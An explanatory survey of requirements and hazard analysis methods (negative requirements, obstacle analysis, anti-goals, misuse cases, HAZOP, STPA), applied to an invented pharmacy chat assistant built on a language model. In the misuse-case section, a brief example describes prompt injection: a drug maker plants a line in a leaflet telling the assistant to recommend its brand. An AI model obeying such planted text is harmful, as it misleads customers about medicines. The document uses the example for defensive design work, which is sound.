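# Misuse cases, HAZOP guide words and STPA for finding language model hazards

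## Requirements, hazards and the systems built on language models

Hazard analysis identifies how a system could cause harm before it does. Safety engineers developed it for systems such as chemical plants and aircraft. Requirements engineers, who work out and write down what a system has to do, use closely related methods. Both groups often start from what the designers want the system to do, then ask how that function could be missing, be distorted or serve someone else's purpose. Their methods include negative requirements, which state what must not happen, and misuse cases, which describe how someone could cause harm through the system. In a HAZOP (hazard and operability) study, a team applies guide words such as NO and MORE to each part of a design. Analysts use STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to look for dangerous commands and poor feedback between the parts of a system, including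 people.

Engineers have begun to apply these methods to products built on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce text in reply. It is not yet clear how well the methods work on these products, because their inventors designed them for systems whose functions someone could write down.

### The basic terms

A requirement is a statement of what a system must do or what property it must have, such as "the electric kettle shall boil a litre of water within four minutes". *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) adds that a requirement exists to satisfy somebody's intent or need, so it can be no better than its writer's understanding of that need.

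A use case describes, step by step, how someone reaches a legitimate goal with a system. *Using Abuse Case Models for Security Requirements Analysis* (McDermott and Fox, 1999) gives one, about a dozen sentences long, for checking a balance at a cash machine. The customer inserts a card and types a PIN. If the PIN is wrong, the machine shows an error message and lets the customer try again, but after the third failure it keeps the card and sends the customer to a teller. If the PIN is correct, the customer chooses the balance from a menu and the machine shows it. The machine then releases the card, and takes it back if nobody removes it within 40 seconds. The use case covers all such visits, including the ones that go wrong. McDermott and Fox distinguish it from a scenario, which describes a single visit, such as one in which Mary Smith types 2384 and learns that she has $1,329.67.

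A loss is an outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, such as a kitchen fire. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough, such as a kettle that keeps heating after the water has boiled away. The kettle may do no harm on a stone worktop, but it will start a fire under a curtain. Leveson and Thomas (2018) illustrate the distinction in the *STPA Handbook* with a nuclear power plant. Whether people die depends on a release of radioactive material, the wind and how near the closest city is, but the engineers control only the release, so the release is the hazard.

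They also want every hazard to be a state that nobody needs the system to be in. An aircraft in flight could crash, but aircraft are meant to fly, so "in flight" is not a hazard. For the same reason, "boiling water in the kettle" is not a hazard, and neither is "gives information about medicines" for a pharmacy's chatbot.

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, which matches the definition in the European Commission's text of *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act. A kettle lid that drips hot water every week may be a smaller risk than a frayed cord that could electrocute someone once in a decade. The international standard that Khlaaf follows defines a failure as the end of a system's ability to perform a required function, or its inability to do so within set limits. If the heating element burns out, the kettle has failed, but this failure is quite safe because the water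 stays cold.

Misuse is use outside the intended purpose. The AI Act concerns misuse that a provider could reasonably foresee from human behaviour or interaction with other systems, much as a kettle maker could foresee someone heating milk in the kettle. Misuse need not be malicious. Van Deursen and Cannegieter, in *Building in security instead of testing it in*, describe a clerk at a web shop who wants to delete one customer's orders, picks "delete all orders" and empties the database for every customer. They call this a "confuse case" and reserve "misuse" for insiders who act on purpose. The wider definition, which includes accidents, is more useful for a product open to the public, because the damage is the same whether or not the user meant it and the operator often cannot tell.

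### Meeting every requirement and still causing harm

The burnt-out kettle is a failure without a hazard. Hazards can also occur without failures, and with software these are more troublesome. Leveson and Thomas give several examples. In one, a rental company in Washington state had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled them, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

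The Mars Polar Lander had sensors on its legs to detect touchdown, at which point the software had to shut off the descent engines. The legs produced false signals as they unfolded. Engineers expected this, but it was not in the software requirements, and the engines stopped 40 metres above the surface.

In 2012, a protection against one hazard helped to produce another when a Tupolev aircraft landed in Moscow. Aircraft software blocks the thrust reversers, which slow a plane on the runway, while the plane appears to be in the air. This plane touched down so softly, in a crosswind, that the switches on its wheels did not register the weight, so the reversers stayed shut. The pilots assumed that the reversers would deploy as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. The plane accelerated instead and eventually hit a highway embankment.

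*Glossary of Requirements Engineering Terminology* (Glinz, 2025) defines an acceptance test as one that assesses whether a system satisfies its requirements. The anti-theft device could have passed such a test. These are cases of incomplete requirements, and a better specification would have saved the lander. Leveson holds roughly this view. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) attributes most software-related losses to requirements errors, in which developers assumed something wrong about the surroundings or the software's task, or left some condition unhandled. Nobody can find these errors by checking the product against the specification, because the errors are in the specification. Someone has to start from the harm and work back. Khlaaf makes a related complaint about AI developers who treat a system as safe if it does what its makers intend.

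### What a language model product consists of

A language model alone turns text into more text, but customers use it as part of a larger system. Leveson and Thomas define a system as a set of components that act together towards a common goal. The analyst chooses the system's boundary, and Leveson and Thomas advise drawing it around the parts the designers have some control over.

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces one message through such a product in eight stages. The user sends the message. An ordinary program, the client, looks up which tools are available and sends the model a combined prompt, meaning all the text the model works from. The model may also draw on stored documents or memory of earlier exchanges. It returns a provisional response with a plan for using tools. The client runs the tools, gathers the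 results, assembles a final prompt, gets the final response and delivers it. The middle stages can repeat many times before the user sees anything.

In this arrangement, the model writes a request to use a tool and the client executes it, so engineers can add a check before execution. The company's standing instructions, the retrieved documents and the user's words all reach the model as text, so a sentence planted in a document can work as an instruction.

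A hazard analysis should include filters and supervising staff, which the eight stages leave out. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), from Iowa State University, counts the layer that validates a model's output, the gate through which results leave and the on-call engineer as parts of the system alongside the model.

A product built on a language model has open-ended output, unlike simpler devices. A valve sits somewhere between shut and open, so an engineer can go through the ways it can be wrong. A payment form has more states, but its author still fixes them. The form accepts only a card number of a certain length, a date and an amount, and the payment goes through, is declined or times out. A language model accepts any text and can return any text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are 50,000^100, or roughly 10^470, possible answers of 100 pieces. Nearly all of them are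 gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to list.

People also can't tell whether an answer is safe just by reading it. "You can take ibuprofen with it" is fine for most people on the antibiotic amoxicillin but dangerous for someone on the blood thinner warfarin, because the combination can cause serious bleeding. Small changes in the question can also matter. In *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) found that one word often made the difference between correct and incorrect output from Codex, OpenAI's early code-writing model. Codex is several generations old and current models are much more capable, but Zhang and colleagues still treat non-determinism, where the same input can produce different outputs, as a basic property of these applications.

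### The pharmacy assistant

The methods are easier to compare when they are all applied to the same product. The invented example here is a chat assistant that a pharmacy chain puts in its app for signed-in customers. The assistant answers questions about medicines, reads the customer's record and can order refills of repeat prescriptions. The chain rents the model from a supplier and cannot retrain it, but has a good deal of control over the other parts.

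| Part | In the pharmacy assistant |
|---|---|
| Model | A general-purpose language model from an outside supplier |
| Standing instructions | Text that the client adds to every prompt: the assistant's tasks, its tone, when to hand over to a pharmacist |
| Retrieved documents | The patient leaflet for each medicine the chain sells |
| Tools | "Read record" returns the customer's medicines, allergies and remaining refills; "place order" sends a refill order to the dispensing system |
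| Input filter | Screens each message and stops those the chain will not process |
| Output filter | Screens each draft reply before the customer sees it |
| User | The customer, or whoever is holding the customer's phone |
| Staff | A duty pharmacist who can take over a conversation, a branch pharmacist who checks orders, and an engineer who can switch the assistant off |

Sindre and Opdahl write in *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases* that "if there is nothing to use, there is nothing to misuse." The other methods need a starting point just as much, so the assistant's two use cases follow in full.

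Use case 1: answer a question about a medicine.

1. The customer types a question about a medicine.
2. The input filter screens the message and lets it through.
3. The client adds the standing instructions and sends the prompt to the model.
4. The model requests the customer's record and the leaflet for the medicine, and the client fetches both.
5. The model drafts an answer, with any warning that applies to this customer.
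6. The output filter screens the draft and lets it through.
7. The customer reads the answer and acts on it.

If the leaflet does not settle the question, or the record points to a conflict with an allergy or another medicine, the assistant passes the conversation to the duty pharmacist.

Use case 2: order a refill.

1. The customer asks for a refill, and the input filter lets the message through.
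2. The model requests the customer's record, and the client fetches it.
3. The model compares the request with the record: the prescription is current, refills remain and the next one is due.
4. The assistant shows the medicine, strength, quantity and collection branch, and asks the customer to confirm.
5. The customer confirms.
6. The model issues a "place order" command, and the client sends it to the dispensing system.
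7. The dispensing system returns an order number, and the assistant passes it on to the customer.
8. The branch pharmacist checks the order and hands over the medicine.

If no refills remain, the assistant offers to contact the prescriber. If the customer does not confirm, it places no order.

The output filter screens every reply in the refill conversation too. The steps differ a lot in how open they are. The "place order" command is close to a payment form, with four fields that an ordinary program could each compare with the record. An analyst could probably list its possible failures in an afternoon. Step 5 of the first use case, where the model drafts an answer, has no fields.

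### How the methods arose

ICI, a British chemical company, developed HAZOP after problems starting up its plants, which were growing fast in the 1960s. Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, recalls a paraxylene plant that took about three years to reach full capacity and a vinyl acetate plant that ICI abandoned within six months of start-up. He traces the method to a 1964 study of the design for a new phenol plant. According to SCI's *Safety first* (2016), three people met three days a week for four months to look for possible deviations and their consequences. ICI tested the full method in 1968. It opened courses to outsiders in 1974, shortly after the Flixborough disaster at another British chemical plant, and the first course was full. A guide was published in 1977. Crawley notes that the original aim was to examine a large continuous plant in its steady state, a process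 very different from a conversation.

Security engineers came to a similar idea by thinking about attackers. In 1999 McDermott and Fox introduced the abuse case for developers who had to build secure software but could not follow the mathematical models that specialists used. Sindre and Opdahl (2000) introduced the misuse case in *Eliciting Security Requirements by Misuse Cases*. Leveson (2004) presented STPA as a new type of hazard analysis in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* and tried it on an aircraft collision-avoidance system and a Canadian public water system.

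In July 2022 Khlaaf and colleagues published one of the early frameworks for analysing the hazards of a generative model, which they had built at OpenAI for Codex. They acknowledged that the hazards and failure modes of machine learning models were often poorly understood, so they measured what Codex could do before asking what harm might follow. That October, *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) reported interviews with machine learning practitioners about STPA and about failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which goes through the ways each part or step can fail. The practitioners liked the structure but doubted that such methods would work on systems with no defined application or with many different ones, such as large language models.

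*Beyond the ML Model* (2023) applied both methods to text-to-image models that artists use. In July 2026, *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applied STPA to AI-assisted safety tools, which engineers had previously used only to analyse other systems.

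## What follows from negating a requirement

The quickest way to turn a requirement into a possible harm is to negate it. For example, "The assistant shall show the quantity before it places an order" becomes "the assistant places an order without showing the quantity". An analyst can negate a hundred requirements in an afternoon. The resulting failures are less informative than they seem, because most of the useful detail comes from facts about the assistant's surroundings, which the analyst has to supply.

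### Negative requirements

A negative requirement, as defined in *What was Said, What was not Said* (2025), requires the absence of an event rather than its presence. An example is "the assistant shall not place an order that the customer has not confirmed". The paper concerns safety specifications in the process industry, which in its author's experience contain mostly positive requirements, partly because their writers assume that suppliers know from experience which faults to prevent. The pharmacy chain could not assume this, because its model supplier has never seen its dispensing system.

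A negative requirement is different from a hazard. Here the hazard is an unconfirmed order waiting in the dispensing queue, and the requirement is a sentence that forbids it. The requirement "the assistant shall not mention competitors' prices" forbids something that isn't a hazard, and the Mars lander had a hazard that no requirement prohibited.

A constraint limits how designers may build the system or how it may carry out a function, for example "all orders go through the existing dispensing system". Requirements and constraints overlap. Haley, Laney and colleagues (2008), in *Security Requirements Engineering*, represent security requirements as constraints. Under this approach, "only the customer can order the customer's refills" limits the refill function.

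A quality requirement concerns how well the system does something, such as replying within five seconds on average. It can still be met after one slow reply, unlike the prohibition, which a single unconfirmed order breaks. "The assistant shall not be inaccurate" is a quality requirement, despite being worded as a prohibition, if the chain would accept one minor error in ten thousand answers.

The word "not" in a requirement is generally a poor guide to what the requirement forbids. For example, "the assistant shall not answer without a warning" and "the assistant shall put a warning in every answer" forbid the same behaviour.

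### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists distinguish safety properties from liveness properties, and the distinction does not depend on how a requirement is worded. Manolios and Trefler credit it to Leslie Lamport in *A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness*. A safety property means that nothing bad ever happens, and a liveness property means that something good eventually happens. "Safety" is a technical term here, and the bad thing could be as mild as serving customers out of turn.

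The exact definitions come from Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of runs. P is a safety property if every run that breaks P does so at some identifiable point, after which nothing can repair it. In symbols, where σᵢ is the first i states of the run σ:

if σ ∉ P, then there is an i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every continuation β.

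P is a liveness property if no finite beginning is ever beyond repair:

for every finite beginning α, there is a continuation β such that αβ ∈ P.

"No unconfirmed order goes through" is a safety property. "Everyone who asks for a refill eventually gets an order number or a refusal" is a liveness property, because the reply could still come however long the customer has waited. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For instance, in "the assistant gives no advice until a pharmacist joins, and a pharmacist does join", the first clause is a safety property and the second is a liveness property.

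Negating the safety property gives "at some point an unconfirmed order goes through", and one such order in a log is enough to establish that. Negating the liveness property gives "someone asks for a refill and never gets a reply". No log can establish this, because every log ends and the reply might come later. Engineers usually avoid this problem by adding a deadline. "Replies within one minute" is a safety property, because a log can show that a minute passed without a reply.

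They can also examine a plan before it runs. *CaMeLoT* (2026) does this for a language model agent that works as a junior security analyst. One of its seven test properties fails if the agent opens a ticket and never resolves or escalates it. The checker can detect this because it has the whole plan.

However, these logics fit language models imperfectly. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), temporal logic, which uses operators such as "always" and "eventually", has become the main way to specify what LLM agents must do. Standard forms of temporal logic assume that a system either has a property or lacks it, but the safety of these agents is a matter of probability. For example, an assistant that omits one warning in ten thousand and an assistant that never warns anyone both lack the property "always warns".

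### Obstacles to a goal

*Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (van Lamsweerde and Letier, 2000) turned negation into a method. Its goals are objectives for the whole system, including the people in it. Van Lamsweerde and Letier observed that first drafts of goals tend to be too ideal. For example, a journal's reviewing system might have the goal that every review comes back within four weeks, although some reviewers will get the deadline wrong and some requests will get lost.

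Their definition of an obstacle has two conditions. Let G be the goal and Dom the domain facts, which are true of the surroundings whatever the software does. Then O is an obstacle to G if:

1. O and Dom together entail that G is false: {O, Dom} ⊨ ¬G
2. O is consistent with Dom: {O, Dom} ⊭ false

The second condition removes failures that cannot happen. Suppose an alarm has to sound whenever a device is running with low pressure. The goal would fail if the alarm were silent while the device was running, starting up and low on pressure. But if the device is never running and starting up at the same time, that combination is not an obstacle.

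To find obstacles, the analyst negates the goal, lists the conditions that the goal's desired result depends on, and supposes that one of them fails. Van Lamsweerde and Letier call this regression. In their example of a meeting scheduler, the goal is that people attend meetings that they know about and find convenient. The negation is that someone misses such a meeting. Attendance requires the meeting to take place, so one obstacle is "the meeting is postponed indefinitely". It also requires the participant to have the right date in mind, so another is "the participant believes the wrong date".

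A set of obstacles is complete if the goal must hold whenever none of them occurs:

{¬O₁, …, ¬Oₙ, Dom} ⊨ G

Van Lamsweerde and Letier illustrate this with reverse thrust on aircraft, the mechanism that failed to deploy in the Tupolev accident. The designers of one system assume that a plane moving on the runway has its wheels turning. Wheels turn only if they are out, are not blocked and are not aquaplaning (sliding on a film of water), so there are three obstacles to the assumption. The list is complete if the wheels of a moving plane always turn when none of these problems is present. Unless the analyst knows that this is true, there could be a fourth cause still to find.

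An analyst can also complete any list of obstacles mechanically by adding "the goal fails and none of the obstacles above has occurred". This makes the list logically complete, even if the analyst has learned nothing new. Van Lamsweerde and Letier treat the added entry as a starting point. The analyst checks whether it is possible and, if it is too vague, looks for its causes.

They tried the method on London's ambulance dispatch system, which had two major failures in October and November 1992. Their obstacles covered the problems that occurred, such as one ambulance taking a mobilisation order meant for another, and many others that could have occurred but did not. This is encouraging, but they made the comparison years later, after accounts of the failures had been published, so it does not show that an analyst in 1991 would have found the same obstacles.

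### A worked example: warning of an interaction

For the pharmacy assistant, let G be "if the customer takes an interacting drug, the answer warns of it". Its negation is "the customer takes an interacting drug and the answer does not warn of it". The next step, regression, is to find what a warning depends on. For this example, we assume the three domain facts below, as if a pharmacist and an engineer had supplied them.

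| Domain fact | Obstacle | How it could happen |
|---|---|---|
| D1: the answer warns of a drug only if the drug is on the record or the customer mentions it | O1: the customer takes an interacting drug that is on no record and does not mention it | A hospital dispenses the customer's warfarin, so the chain has no record of it |
| D2: the answer warns of an interaction only if the leaflet lists it | O2: the customer takes an interacting drug and the leaflet does not list the interaction | The chain still holds last year's leaflet |
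| D3: the answer contains a warning only if the output filter leaves it in | O3: the customer takes an interacting drug and the filter removes the warning | The filter treats a sentence about internal bleeding as graphic content |

Each obstacle, combined with the fact beside it, entails that G is false, and each is possible. But "the customer is not signed in, so there is no record to read" fails the second condition, because the assistant serves only signed-in customers.

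Suppose none of the three obstacles occurs, so the drug is on the record, the leaflet lists the interaction and the filter lets warnings through. G still follows only if we add a further fact, D4: "in these conditions the model always writes the warning". Physics could support the corresponding fact about wheels in the runway example, but nobody has similar grounds for D4. The model will usually write the warning but may occasionally omit it.

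The analyst therefore has to add the remaining obstacle, O4, "the model has everything it needs and omits the warning". This completes the list, but O4 covers everything that could go wrong inside the model, while the record, the leaflet and the filter each gave a specific obstacle that an engineer could work on.

D1 has a similar weakness. O1 makes a missing warning likely but does not entail it, because a model might mention warfarin unprompted in an answer about ibuprofen. Van Lamsweerde's later lecture slides include probabilistic goals and obstacles, which suit a language model better.

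Completeness has a more serious limit. Suppose a customer whose record lists warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is all right for a sore back. The assistant replies that ibuprofen works well for back pain and gives the usual dose. It then adds twelve paragraphs on food, storage and exercise, and the eleventh mentions that ibuprofen can cause serious bleeding in people who take warfarin. The customer stops reading after the dose and takes the tablets.

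The answer did warn of the interaction, so G holds and none of O1 to O4 occurred. The list of obstacles is complete, but it does not cover a harm of the kind G was meant to prevent.

The logic is sound, but the harm depends on the reader and G is only about the text. The analyst could replace G with G′, "the customer notices the warning before acting on the answer". If the analyst also adds D5, "customers do not notice warnings below the first screen", then "the warning is below the first screen" is an obstacle to G′, and the old list is no longer complete. Both changes are necessary. Without D5, nothing in the derivation from G′ leads to the length of the answer.

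Van Lamsweerde and Letier's full method might catch this. They arrange goals in a hierarchy, and the goal above G would be something like "the customer does not take a dangerous combination". Meeting G achieves that goal only if customers read and heed warnings. Van Lamsweerde and Letier also look for obstacles to assumptions like this one, as in the turning wheels example. An analyst who wrote the assumption down and negated it would soon think of buried warnings, unlike one who listed only the requirements on the software.

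### How much the negation contributes

Negating a requirement is not enough to produce a hazard. The negation of "every answer is accurate" is "some answer is inaccurate", which meets the formal definition of an obstacle but doesn't specify which answer is inaccurate, who receives it or what happens as a result. A wrong date for a medicine's first sale hurts nobody, while an answer that buries a warning could cause harm even if every sentence in it is accurate.

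Van Lamsweerde and Letier ran into the same problem in the ambulance study. One goal was that the vehicle location system should report positions accurately, and they identified the obstacle to that goal just by negating it. They would have needed detailed knowledge of the location system to go further, which they did not have. They reasonably add that a designer can plan for wrong positions without knowing why they are wrong. A bare negation can therefore be enough to choose a safeguard, even though it doesn't explain the failure.

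Research on conflicts between goals excludes bare negations. Luo, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *How to Identify Boundary Conditions with Contrasty Metric?*, study boundary conditions, which are circumstances in which several goals cannot all hold. In their example, a mine pump has to run when the water is high and stop when there is methane, so the boundary condition is high water and methane together. The researchers require that removing any one goal would end the conflict, and that the condition is not equivalent to the negation of the goals taken together. *Identifying Boundary Conditions with the Syntax and Semantic Information of Goals* (2022) explains the second rule by saying that such a negation describes only trivial situations.

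The pharmacy assistant could have a similar conflict. The chain might want every answer to fit on one phone screen and to warn of every interaction. Negating either goal gives a long answer or a missing warning. A pharmacist would have to point out that some customers take fifteen medicines, and that for them it may be impossible to meet both goals.

The useful detail in all these cases came from domain knowledge. In another paper, Haley, Laney and colleagues argue that an analyst who considers only the software can produce only goals of the form "X must not occur", with no way to tell whether anyone can satisfy them. If a pharmacist adds that parents often ask about medicines for their children and that children need smaller doses, the analyst can turn "some answer is inaccurate" into "the assistant gives a parent the adult dose for a child", which is a hazard someone can do something about.

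A good argument for the formal step is that it shows an analyst where to look. Van Lamsweerde (2004), in *Elaborating Security Requirements by Construction of Intentional Anti-Models*, points out that an analyst who begins by negating a goal knows where to start, and that it is often easier to think first about what is desired. A pharmacist who is asked "What could go wrong with this assistant?" may not know where to begin. It is much easier to answer "What does a warning need in order to reach the customer?", which is the question that led the analyst to D1 to D3. Van Lamsweerde and Letier report the same effect in the ambulance study, where their procedures helped them identify the domain facts as well as the obstacles.

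Amalio (2009) makes the stronger claim that an analyst can derive threats directly from a model of the requirements, without prior knowledge of attacks, and tests it on one confidentiality property and one integrity property. But a requirements model already includes facts about the system's surroundings, so the method still requires domain knowledge, though not a catalogue of attacks. Negation seems to be a good way to generate questions that other people then have to answer.

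Recent work on machine learning uses obstacles in much this way. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) traces observed failures of an automated braking system to the conditions in the world that defeated the goal. It distinguishes bad weather, which undermines the assumption that pedestrians are visible, from pedestrians too small for the system to detect even in good conditions. In *Regret Dominates Surprise* (2026), engineers respond to repeated surprises from an AI agent by returning to the model of goals and obstacles and adding the new condition as a more specific obstacle. The pharmacy chain could gradually divide O4 into more specific obstacles in this way, but some customers would have to experience each failure first.

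*4D-ARE* (2026) objects that goal-based methods assume consistent behaviour and treat obstacles as exceptions, whereas language model agents need "must not do" rules as their main constraints. It overstates the assumption of consistency, since the ambulance study allowed for crews who press the wrong button. O4 is indeed not an exception in the usual sense, because a model can omit a warning when nothing around it has gone wrong. But more prohibitions would not supply the missing detail, because "The assistant must not omit a warning" has the same content as G.

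### Attackers' goals

The obstacles described so far are accidents. Van Lamsweerde found ordinary obstacle analysis too limited for attacks because it leaves out the attacker's reasons and abilities. An analyst studying aircraft collision avoidance might dismiss as extremely unlikely the possibility that several planes hit neighbouring buildings at almost the same time. That estimate changes completely if the analysis includes terrorists who want to cause such damage.

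He therefore introduced anti-goals, which are the attacker's goals. In his banking example, the bank's goal is that no unauthorised person knows both an account number and its PIN. Negating it gives the first anti-goal, that an unauthorised person knows both. The analyst then asks who would want this (a thief, say) and why (to take money from accounts), which can reveal other ways to reach the same goal. Next, the analyst asks how the attacker could achieve each anti-goal, and breaks down the answers until each is something the attacker can do or a weakness in the software.

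In one branch, the thief takes an account number and tries different PINs. The cash machine in McDermott and Fox's use case blocks this by keeping the card after the third wrong PIN. In the other branch, the thief takes one PIN and tries it on many account numbers. A limit of three attempts per account doesn't stop this, because the thief tries each account only once. Attackers had already used this method in a documented case, so van Lamsweerde rediscovered it rather than predicting it. Negating the requirement gave only "a stranger knows the number and the PIN", and the second branch came from a fact about banking, that many accounts share the same PIN.

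Lin, Nuseibeh and colleagues (2004), in *Using Abuse Frames to Bound the Scope of Security Problems*, use the related term "anti-requirement", which they had introduced with Crook in 2002. It means a malicious user's requirement, such as that traffic lights show the wrong sequence. Van Lamsweerde uses the word more narrowly, for an anti-goal that the attacker can carry out alone, such as trying one PIN on many accounts. In both senses, an anti-requirement is something an attacker wants to happen, and a negative requirement is the designers' attempt to forbid it.

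An anti-goal for the pharmacy assistant might be that someone who has picked up a customer's phone obtains the customer's morphine. The software could follow every step of the refill use case correctly and still allow this, because no step checks who is holding the phone. The pharmacy chain could add a requirement for a fingerprint before each order, but a relative could defeat it by pressing the phone to a sleeping customer's finger. Van Lamsweerde, who had tried the method on only four cases, left open when this cycle of requirements, anti-requirements and countermeasures ends.

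## Misuse cases and abuse cases

The anti-goal "someone who has picked up a customer's phone obtains the customer's morphine" states an outcome, and a misuse case describes, step by step, how the person reaches it. Misuse cases have the same form that developers already use to describe legitimate use. A pharmacist can read one without learning formal logic, and it shows the harmful steps next to the ordinary steps that make them possible.

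### Abuse cases

The abuse case is the older version. McDermott and Fox define it as a complete interaction between a system and one or more actors (outside people or programs) that harms the system, an actor or someone else with a stake in the system. The harm has to occur within the interaction. For example, it is an abuse case if an outsider gets hold of the secret key that protects a session and then posts it on a public website. Getting the key is not enough on its own, because nobody has yet used it to read or change anything.

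McDermott and Fox's example is an online laboratory where students practise attacking and defending computers. It has three abusive actors. The Malicious Student might copy another student's work. McDermott and Fox keep this actor separate from the ordinary Student because the roles differ, even though one person could play both. The Script Kiddie attacks with other people's tools and will spend about 24 hours on an attack. The Nazgul, named after Tolkien's ringwraiths, works for an organisation with a budget, can design new attacks and may spend 90 days on one.

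Abuse case models describe each actor's resources, skills and objectives because designers must later show, by argument or testing, that the actor couldn't carry out the abuse. In 1999, a 40-bit encryption key might have been enough to stop the actor called Script Kiddie, but not the more capable Nazgul. Describing skill is less useful for a chat assistant, because a misuser needs only written prompts and can copy them from a forum.

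### Misuse cases

Sindre and Opdahl describe a misuse case as a function that the system should not allow, the inverse of a use case. In 2005 they defined it as a sequence of actions that harms someone if nothing stops it, and the misuser as whoever starts the sequence, "either intentionally or inadvertently". They give more detail than McDermott and Fox about the steps and countermeasures, and less about the attacker.

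The two methods also use different diagrams. McDermott and Fox draw abuse cases with the usual stick figures and ovals, but on a separate diagram. Sindre and Opdahl put everything on one diagram and invert the colours of the misusers and misuse cases, so use cases are white ovals and misuse cases are black. An analyst can then draw arrows between them. A misuse case "threatens" a use case, and a use case added for protection "mitigates" a misuse case. A misuse case can also "include" a use case when the misuser carries out the ordinary function as part of the attack, for instance by registering as a customer over and over to flood a web shop.

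Sindre and Opdahl first wrote "prevents" and "detects" but later replaced both with "mitigates", a term they took from the requirements engineer Ian Alexander. In *An extended misuse case notation*, Røstad approves of the softer word because a countermeasure rarely removes a threat entirely.

Most of the content is in the text that accompanies the diagram. Sindre and Opdahl's template has more than a dozen fields, including these:

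- The basic path lists the misuser's steps to success, and alternative paths list other routes.
- Capture points are places where the system could prevent or detect the misuse.
- Preconditions are facts the system itself can ensure, and assumptions are facts it cannot.
- The worst case threat is the outcome if the misuse succeeds.
- The misuser profile covers skill, access and intent, and a further field lists who suffers and how.

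The preconditions and assumptions help analysts find defences, because the misuse fails if any of them is false. In Sindre and Opdahl's example, a crook obtains the password of a web shop's operator. One precondition is that the operator can log in over the network, so the shop could prevent this form of misuse by requiring the operator to log in on site.

Sindre and Opdahl (2005), in *Eliciting security requirements with misuse cases*, place the writing of misuse cases within five steps:

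1. Identify the assets that need protection.
2. Set security goals for each asset.
3. Identify threats to each goal, and describe them as misusers and misuse cases.
4. Estimate how likely and how serious each threat is.
5. Write security requirements, weighing the risk against the cost of protection.

Dashti and Radomirović (2018) point out in *An Anti-Pattern for Misuse Cases* that analysts can recognise a misuse only if they already have a security objective in mind, even an unspoken one. The method therefore finds new routes to harms that somebody already cares about.

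### Moves and countermoves

Alexander (2003), in *Misuse Cases*, compares misuse case analysis to chess. A driver wants to use a car and a thief wants to steal it, so the designers add a lock. The thief breaks in and shorts the ignition, so the designers lock the transmission or have the key send a digital code. The design now needs software as well as hardware, and the thief can attack the software too. Alexander considers it wishful thinking to try to neutralise every threat, and would stop when more protection costs more than it is worth.

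Dashti and Radomirović illustrate the game with a political party's website. The registration form rejects any email address that already has an account, so anyone can type in a public figure's address and learn whether that person has joined. The designers respond by showing everyone the same message and emailing the real answer to the address entered. But a stranger can then use the form to send unwanted email to anybody, so the site also has to count the messages it sends to each address.

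To find these problems, the analysts needed only to follow the registration use case closely, and they needed no knowledge of hacking techniques. Dashti and Radomirović contrast this with misuse cases they call orphans, which include no use case of the system. One of their examples, from Røstad, is an "overflow attack" against a user name field, which an analyst could list for nearly any text box.

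The equivalent for a language model would be a black oval labelled "prompt injection", which means planting instructions in text that the model reads. The label would fit every product, so analysts would learn nothing about this one from it. "A drug maker adds a line to its leaflet telling the assistant to recommend its brand" is a proper misuse case for the pharmacy because the attack uses the step where the client fetches the leaflet.

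Røstad added a way to mark insiders, who already have authorised access, separately from outside attackers, and a way to mark vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses a misuser can exploit. Her main example is a hospital's records system. Staff normally see only the records of patients on their ward, but they can override this restriction in an emergency. The override has to work at all times, so curious staff can also use it to snoop.

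Alexander extended the method to failures that no attacker causes. He suggests drawing the weather as an agent that "intends" to make a car skid, because people are good at reasoning about hostile intentions. This leads designers to add traction control, as thinking about the thief led them to add the lock. He is aware that the metaphor may look frivolous. *Misuse Cases for Identifying System Dependability Threats* (Sindre and Opdahl, 2008) also applies misuse cases to availability, reliability and robustness.

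### Two misuse cases for the pharmacy assistant

For the pharmacy assistant, suppose the assets are the medicines and the customers' health. One goal is that a customer's medicine goes only to that customer or someone they have chosen. Another is that nobody is harmed by asking the assistant for help.

Misuse case 1: collect another person's morphine.

1. A relative picks up the customer's unlocked phone and opens the app, which is still signed in.
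2. The relative asks for a refill of morphine, and the input filter lets the message through.
3. The assistant finds that a refill is due and shows the medicine, strength, quantity and collection branch.
4. The relative changes the branch to one where nobody knows the customer, and confirms.
5. The client sends the order, and the assistant passes on the order number.
6. The relative gives the number at the counter and leaves with the morphine.

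Misuse case 2: rely on the assistant in an emergency.

1. A customer whose record lists a penicillin allergy takes amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, from a dentist who has not seen the record. The customer's lips begin to swell.
2. The customer asks the assistant whether this is a normal side effect.
3. The assistant finds the allergy on the record and passes the conversation to the duty pharmacist, as the use case requires.
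4. The app shows "A pharmacist will be with you shortly". Four other customers are waiting.
5. The customer takes this to mean that the problem is not urgent, and waits.
6. The customer struggles to breathe before the pharmacist joins.

| Field | Collect another person's morphine | Rely on the assistant in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Misuser profile | A relative with access to the phone, hostile, with no technical skill | A frightened customer who means no harm |
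| Precondition | The app stays signed in | The assistant can put a conversation in a queue |
| Assumption | The customer leaves the phone unlocked | The customer trusts the app to recognise an emergency |
| Alternative path | A friend of the relative collects the order | The assistant asks several questions about the symptoms first |
| Worst case threat | The relative takes an overdose, and the customer has no pain relief | The customer dies while waiting |
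| Capture points | A PIN at step 4, an identity check at step 6 | An instruction to call an ambulance before step 3 |

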